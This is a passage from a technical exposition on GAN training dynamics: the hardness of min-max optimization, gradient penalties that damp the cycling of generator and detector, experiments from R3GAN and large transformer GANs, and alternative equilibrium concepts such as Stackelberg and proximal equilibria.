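In ordinary minimization, gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, even when the loss has many valleys. It does so because the loss acts as a potential, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the two-player version of this problem is PPAD-hard. A fast algorithm for it would also yield fast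 algorithms for a whole class of problems with no known fast algorithm, including computing Nash equilibria in general games. They interpret the result as showing that gradient descent-ascent has no potential to guide it, which is consistent with its tendency to cycle.

Earlier hardness proofs for games relied on one player imitating the other. But in a zero-sum game, as in mimicry, if one player gains by being close to the other, the other gains by getting away. For their proof, Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore built games in which the players either solve one hard problem or, if they end up close together, solve another.

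Their result assumed that PPAD problems have no fast algorithms. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption for algorithms that learn about the game only by querying the objective's value and gradient at points they choose, as gradient training does. In the worst case, the number of queries these algorithms need grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even with unlimited computation between queries. But a polynomial number is enough when the objective is concave for the maximizing player.

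The problem can be hard even for simple objectives. In a further paper, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved PPAD-hardness for objectives in which every term is at most a product of two variables and no variable appears in more than three terms. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves hardness in only two dimensions, but for CLS, a smaller class of problems that also includes finding the stationary points of gradient descent.

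These hardness results cover the worst case, and a GAN trained on photographs may be far easier to solve. Cycling is also a separate problem from hardness. Gradient training circles around the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium at $(0, 0)$, even though one line of algebra is enough to find it.

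## What makes the contest settle

The Dirac-GAN circles because nothing flattens the detector once the imitation is perfect. The usual remedy is a zero-centered gradient penalty, which raises the detector's loss whenever its slope is not zero. This penalty is enough by itself in the two-parameter game, but training large networks often requires other measures as well.

### Friction on the detector

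The Dirac-GAN's detector has the same slope $\psi$ everywhere, so the penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, where $\gamma$ sets its strength. The detector now maximizes $L - \frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, while the mimic's loss stays as it was. With infinitely small steps, the players move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -f'(\theta\psi)\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta - \gamma\psi.$$

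The terms that kept the pair on a circle still cancel, but a new one remains:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta^2+\psi^2) = -2\gamma\psi^2.$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore falls whenever the detector has any slope. If the detector is flat while the mimic is still off target, the detector starts to tilt again, so the distance cannot stall there. With the loss $f(t)=t$, the two equations combine into $\theta'' + \gamma\theta' + \theta = 0$, which also describes a weight on a spring with friction $\gamma$.

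Mescheder and colleagues give the eigenvalues at the equilibrium as

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}.$$

With $f'(0)=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.25 \pm 0.97i$. The real part is now negative, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. A mimic that starts at 1 still overshoots the target, but it turns back at −0.44 instead of −1, and after a full turn it is at 0.20.

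At $\gamma = 2|f'(0)|$ the square root is zero and the rotation disappears. Increasing the penalty further slows the approach. At $\gamma=10$ one eigenvalue is about $-0.10$, and the approach is slower than at $\gamma=0.5$. The penalty keeps the detector almost flat, which leaves little information for a mimic that learns only from the detector's slope.

### The convergence theorem

For a general network, the steepness of the detector varies from place to place, so an engineer has to choose where to measure it. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions:

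$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2.$$

$R_1$ measures the detector's gradient at genuine samples, and $R_2$ measures it at imitations. This gradient is with respect to the sample, such as the pixels of a photograph, rather than the detector's parameters.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, whether the players update simultaneously or in turn. The theorem assumes that some setting of the mimic's parameters reproduces the target exactly, and that the equilibrium detector gives a score of zero to the target and its immediate surroundings. The loss must satisfy $f'(0)\neq 0$ and $f''(0)<0$, as the 2014 loss does with values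 of ½ and −¼. The detector must also be flexible enough to respond whenever the mimic departs slightly from the target. Many parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function, so the equilibria form a surface rather than a point. The theorem requires this surface to be smooth and guarantees convergence to some point on it.

The proof examines a matrix of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -K^{\mathsf T} \\ K & -Q \end{pmatrix}.$$

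$K$ describes how a change in the mimic moves the detector, and $Q$ describes the pull that returns a displaced detector to equilibrium. The zero in the top left means that the mimic has no such pull of its own. By the assumption about flexibility, any real change in the mimic also moves the detector, so the pull on the detector damps the motion of both players.

Part of $Q$ comes from the penalty and part from the detector's ordinary loss. When the imitation is perfect, a detector that scores some samples high and others low has a higher loss than one that scores every sample zero. This extra loss is proportional to $|f''(0)|$ and damps the detector even without the penalty. Nagarajan and Kolter's 2017 theorem covers cases where this damping is enough because, near the equilibrium, target and mimic occupy the same region, so any unnecessary slope in the detector produces wrong scores on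 actual samples. The Dirac-GAN lacks this damping because its only genuine sample is at 0.

Neither theorem covers the start of training, when the mimic is far from the target. Mescheder and colleagues also left open what happens when the mimic cannot match the target exactly or the data are finite, as in every practical GAN. In their experiments on simple two-dimensional targets, $R_1$ and $R_2$ did only slightly better than no penalty. On photographs, however, training without a penalty soon suffered mode collapse, while $R_1$ gave stable training on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet and on faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024.

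### Why Wasserstein GANs can keep moving

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou introduced the Wasserstein GAN in 2017 to give a distant mimic a direction for improvement, which the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not provide. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the least work needed to move one distribution's probability onto the other. For the Dirac-GAN it is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the mimic approaches the target. To estimate this distance, the Wasserstein GAN uses the loss $f(t)=t$ and limits the detector's steepness, originally by clipping each of its parameters to a fixed range.

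Suppose the limit is 1. The best detector then has a slope of 1 when the mimic is to the right of the target and −1 when it is to the left. If the detector always reached that slope before the mimic moved, the mimic would always move toward the target. But engineers usually allow the detector a fixed number of updates. As the mimic crosses the target, the best slope jumps from 1 to −1. The gradient that moves the slope is $\theta$, which is almost zero there, so the detector's slope changes too slowly to reach the new best value in time. While the slope is between −1 and 1, clipping has no effect, and the game is the undamped Dirac-GAN again. Mescheder and colleagues proved that this game does not, in general, converge for any fixed step size.

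WGAN-GP, which Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in the same year, replaces clipping with a one-centered gradient penalty. In the Dirac-GAN this penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi|-1)^2$, which is lowest at slopes of 1 and −1. When the mimic reaches the target, the detector's slope should be zero, but the penalty pushes it away from zero. This push does not shrink near the equilibrium, so with a fixed step size the detector keeps jumping.

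Training with the Wasserstein loss and a zero-centered penalty converges in the Dirac-GAN, because the eigenvalue formula depends only on $f'(0)$, and Mescheder and colleagues extend their general theorem to this loss. The loss itself therefore does not cause the failure to converge. A method that fails to converge can still be useful, as WGAN-GP has produced good images, though Mescheder and colleagues left the explanation to later research.

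### Other ways to damp the game

Instance noise is a random disturbance that an engineer adds to every sample, genuine or not, before the detector receives it. It spreads a target concentrated at one point over a region, which brings back the natural damping of Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the eigenvalues in the Dirac-GAN become

$$f''(0)\sigma^2 \pm \sqrt{f''(0)^2\sigma^4 - f'(0)^2}.$$

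These are the eigenvalues of a gradient penalty with $\gamma = 2|f''(0)|\sigma^2$. The match is expected, because Roth and colleagues derived their penalty in 2017 as an approximation to instance noise. With the 2014 loss, the rotation disappears at $\sigma^2=2$. With the Wasserstein loss, $f''(0)$ is zero and noise provides no damping. Noise also blurs the samples, which makes differences finer than the noise harder for the detector to pick up.

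Another approach is to let the two players learn at different rates. In 2017 Heusel and colleagues proved that this can lead to a local Nash equilibrium, because a fast detector stays close to its best response while a slow mimic changes. Their proof assumes that the best detector varies continuously with the mimic, which is not true of the Dirac-GAN. Separate rates did not help there because a detector that learns $r$ times as fast as the mimic changes the eigenvalues from $\pm f'(0)i$ to $\pm\sqrt{r}f'(0)i$, which speeds up the rotation but leaves the real parts at zero. A faster detector does amplify damping that already exists. With $f'(0)=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a detector that learns 16 times as fast as the mimic removes the rotation.

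Extragradient and optimistic updates change only the direction of each step, not the losses. If you are moving around a circle, the direction you will be traveling a little later points slightly inward from where you are now. Extragradient takes a trial step to measure this later direction, while optimistic updates estimate it by extrapolation. In the Dirac-GAN with $f(t)=t$, each extragradient step of size $h$ multiplies the radius by $\sqrt{1-h^2+h^4}$. Optimistic updates do about as well with half as many gradient calculations.

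Extragradient's damping weakens as the step size shrinks. It needs about 460 steps of size 0.1 to bring the players ten times closer to equilibrium, but about 46,000 steps of size 0.01. Ordinary simultaneous updates with a penalty of $\gamma=0.5$ need about 113 steps at the larger size and 940 at the smaller. Engineers often have to use small steps for other reasons, and looking ahead then has little benefit.

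Consensus optimization, which Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger proposed in 2017, adds the squared size of both players' gradients to both losses. This penalizes positions where either player's gradient is large. In the Dirac-GAN the eigenvalues become $-\gamma f'(0)^2 \pm f'(0)i$, so training spirals inward at any penalty strength $\gamma > 0$. But gradients can also be small at points that are not equilibria, and Mescheder and colleagues warn that the method can make such points attractive, especially in deep networks.

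Nagarajan and Kolter proposed a milder version that adds only the detector's squared gradient, and only to the mimic's loss. This steers the mimic away from positions where the detector would learn quickly. In the Dirac-GAN, it has much the same effect as a gradient penalty, although it constrains the mimic rather than the detector.

### The R3GAN experiments

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* contains the most direct test of $R_1$ and $R_2$ on a modern GAN. Published in January 2025, it introduced R3GAN, which combines both penalties with the "paired" loss, where each imitation is compared with a genuine sample. Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss and either penalty converges locally under assumptions similar to those of the 2018 theorem.

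They then compared four combinations on StackedMNIST, a collection in which each image stacks three handwritten digits as its red, green and blue layers. All 1,000 possible three-digit sequences are equally common, so a separate digit classifier can count how many of them the mimic produces. The KL divergence measures how unevenly the mimic produces them, and is zero when the spread is perfectly even.

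| Loss | Penalty | Varieties produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | $R_1$ | Training diverged | – |
| Paired | $R_1$ | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Using both penalties together made training stable with either loss, and the choice of loss determined how much of the target the mimic copied. The classic version produced 693 varieties but must have strongly favored some of them, because its KL divergence was higher than the 0.37 it would have had if it had produced them all equally often.

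The theorem applies only near the equilibrium and is therefore consistent with the failure of $R_1$ alone. Early in training, imitations look nothing like genuine samples, so a penalty at the genuine samples hardly affects the detector's behavior at the imitations. When training diverged, the detector's gradient at the imitations exploded, and varying the strength of $R_1$ from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this. The Dirac-GAN cannot reproduce this failure because its detector has the same slope everywhere, which makes $R_1$ and $R_2$ identical.

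Huang and colleagues also ran the full R3GAN design on StackedMNIST and compared it with earlier systems.

| System | Type | Varieties produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | GAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| VEEGAN | GAN | 150 | 2.95 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 940 | 0.42 |
| WGAN-GP | GAN | 959 | 0.73 |
| PacGAN | GAN | 992 | 0.28 |
| Adv. DSM | Score matching with an adversarial loss | 1,000 | 1.49 |
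| PresGAN | GAN | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| VAEBM | Energy-based model | 1,000 | 0.087 |
| DDGAN | Hybrid of GAN and diffusion | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| MEG | Energy-based model | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| R3GAN | GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 |

These systems differ in their networks as well as their losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties. But WGAN-GP's 959 varieties show that a method can copy most of a target even if it fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN.

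On FFHQ-256, a collection of face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75 (lower is better), compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the standard GAN design that Huang and colleagues started from. Most of the improvement came from the network rather than the loss. In a series of shorter runs, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, and removing its many special features worsened the score to 12.46. The new loss and penalties lowered it only to 11.65, and modern network components then lowered it to 7.05.

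They argue that the stable loss made the new network possible, since many of StyleGAN2's features existed to stabilize training. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, because they never trained the new network with the old loss. The stripped-down StyleGAN2 also trained stably on faces with $R_1$ alone, although $R_1$ alone had failed on StackedMNIST. Whether one penalty is enough evidently depends on the network and the data.

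### Larger networks

An exact gradient penalty is awkward in very large networks because training has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which much of the software for such networks does not support. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) approximates the penalty by adding a little noise to each genuine sample and penalizing the squared change in the detector's score. For small noise, the squared change is roughly proportional to the squared gradient.

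Lin and colleagues used this approximate $R_1$ penalty to turn a video diffusion model into a one-step generator. The generator and the detector had about 8 billion parameters each. Without the penalty, the detector's loss quickly fell to almost zero and the generator produced plain colored panels. With it, the detector's loss stayed above zero and training worked, but only for a while. They took their image model after 350 generator updates, before its quality began to decline, and trained it on video for another 300. They also used a moving average of the generator's parameters, which would hide small oscillations. The penalty prevented a collapse, but the generator and detector did not necessarily reach an equilibrium.

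Training lasted longer in *SeedVR2* (2025), which restores damaged or low-quality video in one step. With approximate versions of both $R_1$ and $R_2$, training ran for thousands of iterations without mode collapse. However, restoration is easier than generating video from noise alone, because the generator also receives a degraded copy of the target video.

In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) trained GANs from scratch using transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They used approximate $R_1$ and $R_2$ with the paired loss at four model sizes, but the penalties did not make one learning rate work for every size. The second-smallest model diverged at the learning rate used for the smallest. The same learning rate changes the output of a wider network more at each step, so the researchers reduced the rate in proportion to the width. All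 four sizes then trained stably, and larger ones gave better images. The largest reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.18 on ImageNet. Training the detector to also match the features of a pretrained vision model improved the images further.

In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another transformer GAN with the $R_1$ and $R_2$ gradient penalties together. They tried three strengths, and training diverged each time, with distances above 170 after 20 passes through the data. They attribute this to the generator's freedom to change which random input produces which image. The detector compares only the overall distributions, so the generator can keep drifting from one assignment to another.

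They solved this by restraining the mimic as well. An extra term in its loss penalizes the squared difference between each input and the image it produces, which favors one particular assignment. With a suitable strength, the distance after 20 passes fell to about 54. But this term also pulls the generator away from the target, so its strength has to decrease during training. After 100 passes, the distance was 29.4 with a constant term and 8.5 with a decreasing one. The final one-step model reached 2.38.

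*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a year after R3GAN, is an apparent counterexample because it used no gradient penalty. The researchers started with models that turn noise into an image by following a learned velocity, and they had the detector judge the velocities instead of finished images. They updated the detector 16 times for each update of the generator. Ten passes through the data with this method improved one model's distance on ImageNet from 8.26 to 3.63, while the same amount of extra training with its original loss gave 8.64.

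The detector in this system is not as free as the missing penalty suggests. Its score for a velocity is the rate at which its output changes along that velocity, so the score is itself a slope. The loss pulls the score toward 1 for genuine velocities and toward −1 for generated ones. If the two velocities are identical, they receive the same score $a$, and the loss is

$$(a-1)^2 + (a+1)^2 = 2a^2 + 2.$$

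When the imitation is perfect, the ordinary loss is lowest at zero slope, so it acts as a zero-centered gradient penalty. Lin and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, arguing that the move to continuous time reduces the problem of vanishing gradients.

### Damping in a real arms race

A GAN engineer controls both players and can give the detector a handicap, such as $R_1$ or $R_2$. Suppose the mimic is at 1 in the Dirac-GAN with the 2014 loss. Without a handicap, the detector can keep increasing its slope until it is almost certain that the sample is an imitation. With $\gamma=0.5$, its best slope is only about 0.67, and it then assigns a 66% probability that the sample is fake. The handicap does the detector no harm once the imitation is perfect, but until then the detector would do better without it. A bird that hunts hoverflies or a bank that checks for forged notes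 has no reason to accept such a handicap to keep the contest stable. The success of $R_1$ and $R_2$ is therefore poor evidence that natural arms races settle.

A real detector may still have its own reasons to be less steep. If close scrutiny takes time or energy, it reduces the detector's payoff in the same way as a gradient penalty, and a detector with nothing left to catch would gradually become less steep. A varied target can have a similar effect through the damping in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. If real wasps vary in all the ways that hoverflies differ from them, a bird with needlessly strict criteria for wasps will misjudge real ones and get stung. This fails when the target is very uniform, as in the Dirac-GAN, because the detector can then hold a mistaken preference that no genuine sample exposes.

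Foresight by just one player can also damp the contest. If the mimic responds to the slope the detector is about to have, rather than its present one, the Dirac-GAN spirals inward even when the detector is unrestrained. The same happens if only the detector looks ahead. A forger might plan this way, but hoverflies evolve without such foresight, because natural selection favors those that survive the birds around them now.

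## Where real training comes to rest

In the ideal game of Goodfellow and colleagues, training ends at a Nash equilibrium where the generator imitates the data perfectly. Penalties and careful step sizes can make a real GAN settle too, but it may not settle at that equilibrium or any other Nash equilibrium, and some games don't have one.

### A mimic that cannot match its target

Engineers often restrict a generator to keep training stable, for example by capping how far each layer can stretch its input. The generator then cannot reproduce its training data exactly, and the usual proof that an equilibrium exists no longer applies. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) showed in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that the game can then have no equilibrium.

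In their example, the target is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ in every direction. The mimic turns standard normal noise $z$ into $Wz + u$, where a limit on the norm of $W$ prevents $W$ from stretching the noise. The mimic can put its center $u$ anywhere, but its output is always narrower than the target. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium under the 2014 loss, provided the noise has as many dimensions as the target. They proved the same for a Wasserstein GAN with a quadratic transport cost, and for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN in one dimension.

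A one-dimensional case with $\sigma = 2$ shows why. The closest imitation has its center at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best detector against it gives a sample at $x$ the score

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-0.375x^2}},$$

which is 0.33 at the center and 0.94 at $x = 3$, because samples far from the center are mostly genuine. If this detector stays fixed, the mimic gains by shifting its whole output to one side. Suppose it moves its center to 3. The best detector then scores samples at 3 only 0.14 and samples at 0 as high as 0.98, so the mimic gains by moving back. The general proof works in the same way. Against the detector that is best for its current position, the mimic's loss is a strictly concave function of $u$, which has no minimum, so some shift always helps.

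However, both Wasserstein games do have a Nash equilibrium if the target is narrower than anything the limited mimic can produce. The detector then gives higher scores to the center, where the mimic already is.

### Freezing the detector

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested three kinds of trained GAN: a Wasserstein GAN with clipping, WGAN-GP, and SN-GAN, which uses the 2014 loss and limits how much each of the detector's layers can stretch its input. They trained each on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on celebrity photographs (CelebA). After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the detector and trained the generator alone for another 10,000.

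In all six runs, the generator's objective improved rapidly from the start while the images deteriorated. The generator could not have improved its objective this way at a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing slightly on its own. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) saw the same pattern with an SN-GAN trained on CIFAR-10 in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*.

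As in the coin example, a mimic can raise its score against a fixed detector by looking less like the target. The detector's scores may be badly wrong for images unlike those its generator has been producing, and once the detector stops learning, nothing corrects these errors. The same risk applies to any fixed detector that a mimic can keep training against, especially if the mimic has access to the detector's gradient.

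However, the experiment does not show that training had settled, because the generator would also gain against a frozen detector if the two networks were in the middle of a cycle. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether both networks had stopped changing before the freeze.

### How a saddle can hold the mimic

It may seem impossible for a mimic to stay where it is if it could gain by moving. In ordinary minimization, a point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, called a saddle, does not hold the parameters for long, because any small disturbance sends them downhill. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, constructed a game in which the detector's response turns a saddle into a resting place. The mimic controls $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the detector controls $\varphi$, and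 each minimizes its own loss:

$$L_G = (\theta_2 - \varphi\theta_1 - 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \varphi\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_D = \varphi(5\theta_1 + 4\theta_2 - 9).$$

Both gradients are zero at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$, but this point is not a Nash equilibrium. With $\varphi$ fixed at 0, the mimic's loss is $(\theta_2-1)^2 - \frac{1}{2}(\theta_1-1)^2$, which falls if $\theta_1$ moves away from 1 in either direction.

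For small displacements $a = \theta_1 - 1$ and $b = \theta_2 - 1$, training with infinitely small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a + \varphi, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2b + 2\varphi, \qquad \frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -5a - 4b.$$

If the detector is frozen at $\varphi = 0$, the displacement $a$ grows exponentially, from 0.01 to 1 in about 4.6 units of time. If the detector keeps learning, a positive $a$ pushes $\varphi$ below zero, and a sufficiently negative $\varphi$ pushes $a$ back. The eigenvalues, about $-0.18$ and $-0.41 \pm 3.27i$, all have negative real parts, so small disturbances die out while the players rotate around the point.

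Berard and colleagues call this dynamic stability and compare it to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a stationary saddle, but a fast enough rotation traps it. Physicists use a similar effect to trap ions. In the game, if the detector learns at $r$ times the mimic's rate, the equations above settle only when $r$ is greater than $2/11$, or about 0.18. With a slower detector, the rotation is too slow to keep the mimic near the resting point.

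A Nash equilibrium is stable in a different sense, which is that neither player can lower its loss while the other stays fixed. In a zero-sum game, a strict local Nash equilibrium (one where each player's loss curves upward in every direction that player can move) is also stable when both players learn at once with small enough steps. In other games, training can move away from even a strict one.

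### Rotation and saddles in trained networks

To find out whether real GANs behave like this, Berard and colleagues trained networks on three datasets. The simplest was 10,000 samples from a mixture of two one-dimensional normal distributions. The others were MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for CIFAR-10 they used a deep residual network. They tried both the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP on each dataset.

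They looked for rotation with a measure they call the path-angle. They drew a straight line through parameter space from the random starting values to the best-performing values found in training, and extended it slightly beyond. At points along the line, they measured the cosine of the angle between the line and the two players' joint gradient. If the endpoint only attracts, the gradient runs along the line and reverses direction at the endpoint, so the cosine switches sign. If the players only rotate, the gradient is perpendicular to the line along most of its length, so the cosine is near zero there. But the line narrowly misses the center of rotation, and where it passes closest, the circular motion runs parallel to it, which produces a bump in the cosine.

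Every combination of loss and data produced a bump. WGAN-GP on the Gaussian mixture had a bump without a sign switch, which indicates almost pure rotation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both losses showed attraction as well as rotation. The Dirac-GAN and the other small systems could not provide this evidence, which comes from networks that produce recognizable images. The cosines were tiny, below 0.02 on the images, because a single line captures very little of the motion in so many dimensions, so the bump shows that the networks rotate but is a poor guide to how much.

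The eigenvalues of the joint system show more clearly how rotation, represented by their imaginary parts, compares with attraction, represented by their real parts. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the plotted imaginary parts extend to about 1,000 and the real parts to about 700. With WGAN-GP on the same data, the imaginary parts extend only to about 600, while the real parts extend to about 500,000. Rotation was present in both, but attraction was much larger relative to rotation with WGAN-GP.

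Berard and colleagues then tested for local Nash equilibria by computing the curvature of each player's loss with the other player fixed. At such an equilibrium, each player's loss is at a local minimum, so it doesn't curve downward in any direction. The generator's loss curved downward in some directions in every case, so the generator was at a saddle. On CIFAR-10 its largest curvatures by magnitude ranged from roughly −200 to 800, and with the non-saturating loss the detector was at a saddle too.

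These networks nevertheless produced good images. Berard and colleagues measured quality by the inception score, which is higher when a classifier can recognize the images and they are varied. On MNIST, the non-saturating GAN scored 8.97 and WGAN-GP 9.46, compared with 9.9 for real digits. On CIFAR-10, they scored 7.33 and 7.65. Berard and colleagues therefore question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium to work well.

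The evidence that these points are not Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative curvature rules out a local Nash equilibrium, but stability requires every eigenvalue to have the right sign, and the researchers could compute only the largest ones. Some of these had the wrong sign for WGAN-GP on the Gaussian mixture, although its output was about as good as that of the stable runs. The endpoints were also the best-performing parameters rather than the last ones, and the gradients there were lower than elsewhere on the line but not zero.

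The choice of algorithm also mattered. On the Gaussian mixture, extragradient reached a point with very small gradients, while plain gradient descent did not appear to converge. On the image data, the researchers tested a version of extragradient built on Adam, the standard adaptive form of gradient descent. Adam alone sometimes ended at unstable points, including on CIFAR-10.

### Letting the mimic move first

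If trained GANs rest at points that are not Nash equilibria, another kind of solution may describe those points better. The main candidates differ in how the detector can respond when the mimic moves.

| Solution | What holds there | When it is certain to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither player gains by moving while the other stays fixed | When the mimic can match the target exactly, but not in general |
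| Proximal equilibrium | The mimic does not gain by moving if the detector can make a limited adjustment | For some Wasserstein GANs, under extra conditions |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | The mimic does not gain by moving if the detector then makes its best response | When the payoff is continuous and both sets of parameters are closed and bounded |
| Local minimax point | The same, for small moves by both players | When a Stackelberg equilibrium exists and the detector's every local maximum is a sharply curved global one |
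| Mixed equilibrium | Neither player gains by changing the odds with which it chooses among strategies | Under the same conditions as a Stackelberg equilibrium |

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that a GAN is a sequential game by construction. The expression $\min_G\max_D V$ means that the mimic commits to a strategy and the detector then responds. The solution to such a game is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the mimic minimizes the payoff of the best detector it could face. In the Gaussian example with $\sigma = 2$, the mimic's equilibrium distribution has center 0 and standard deviation 1. Shifting to one side would help the mimic against a fixed detector but not against one that responds. The mimic can still be detected at this equilibrium, since the best detector labels 66% of single samples correctly.

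Jin and colleagues give a simple zero-sum example. The mimic chooses $x$ to lower $f$ and the detector chooses $y$ to raise it, where

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2.$$

With $y$ fixed at 0, the mimic gains by moving away from $x = 0$, so $(0,0)$ is not a Nash equilibrium. But the detector's best response to $x$ is $y = 2.5x$, which makes the payoff $5.25x^2$, and the mimic then does best at $x = 0$. Under gradient training with infinitely small steps, the players circle $(0,0)$ forever if their learning rates are equal, spiral inward if the detector learns faster, and spiral outward if it learns more slowly.

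A faster detector helps more generally. Jin and colleagues proved that, as the detector's relative speed increases without limit, the stable stationary points of gradient training become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases, where the detector's payoff has no curvature in some direction. The Dirac-GAN is degenerate at its equilibrium, which is why a faster detector only made it rotate faster. At any fixed ratio of speeds, training can settle at points that are not local minimax, and some local minimax points can be unstable.

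The existence of a Stackelberg equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that gradient training can settle there. In another of their examples, $f(x,y) = 0.2xy - \cos y$, the mimic does best at $x = 0$, where the detector has two equally good responses, $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$. Against either response alone, the mimic would gain by moving away from 0, in a direction that depends on the response. It does best to stay only because the detector would answer such a move by switching to the other response. Gradient descent takes into account only the detector's current response, so it pushes the mimic away from the solution. Some games of this kind have no local minimax point, and the best local definition was still under discussion in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023). These distinctions disappear when the payoff is convex for the mimic and concave for the detector.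 *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) proves that every interior stationary point is then both a Nash equilibrium and a minimax point.

Training can aim for a Stackelberg equilibrium by building the detector's response into the mimic's update. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) had the leader (here the mimic) follow a gradient that accounts for how the best response of the follower (the detector) would change. They proved that in zero-sum games this method's only stable stationary points are Stackelberg equilibria. In their GAN experiments, the method removed the rotation and often reached a good solution at learning rates that caused ordinary training to cycle.

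In these experiments, ordinary simultaneous training also sometimes settled at points that were Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria, and both networks performed well there. Berard and colleagues may have found such points, but they did not check whether their saddles were Stackelberg equilibria.

### A detector with limited room to respond

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the detector does not respond at all, and a Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that it responds perfectly. Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a compromise by replacing the payoff with

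$$V_\lambda(D,G) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(\tilde D,G) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tilde D - D\|^2.$$

Here the detector can change from $D$ to $\tilde D$ after the mimic moves, but larger changes are penalized more. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. When $\lambda$ is 0, the detector responds freely, which gives the Stackelberg solution. As $\lambda$ grows toward infinity, the detector becomes fixed and the definition approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Any mimic and detector that form a proximal equilibrium at one value of $\lambda$ also form one at every smaller value.

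Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between detectors by how much their slopes differ on genuine samples. For a Wasserstein GAN with a quadratic cost, they prove that the best mimic forms a proximal equilibrium if the best detectors for all possible mimics form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is the best detector for some other mimic. The cost determines the value of $\lambda$ at which this equilibrium holds. For the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, the result requires a similar condition and a lower limit on how far probability has to move between the two distributions. A deep network does not automatically satisfy either condition.

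They then repeated the frozen-detector experiment with $\lambda = 0.1$. At each generator update, a fresh copy of the frozen detector could take 50 steps in response. The objective and the images now changed little in five of the six runs. In the exception, WGAN-GP on CelebA, the objective still fell, but only a third as far as before. A modest ability to respond was evidently enough to keep most of these generators in place.

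Sidheekh and colleagues used the same idea to estimate how close a trained GAN is to each kind of equilibrium. They started from the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by deviating, and modified it so that the detector could respond to the mimic's deviation. On converged Wasserstein GANs, the modified gap stayed near zero for $\lambda$ up to about 1. It rose sharply at around 10 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but only at around 10,000 on MNIST. The MNIST generator therefore had little to gain by deviating even when the detector was much less free to respond, which puts it closer to a Nash equilibrium. These are estimates, because computing the gap exactly would require solving the same hard optimization problems that make GANs difficult.

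Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained GANs on the modified payoff from the start. On CIFAR-10, the inception score rose from 5.12 to 5.72 for a small SN-GAN and from 2.52 to 4.23 for a large Wasserstein GAN with clipping. The detector took 20 steps per generator update with the modified payoff and 5 with the standard one, so some of the gain may come from the extra detector training.

### Mixtures of mimics and detectors

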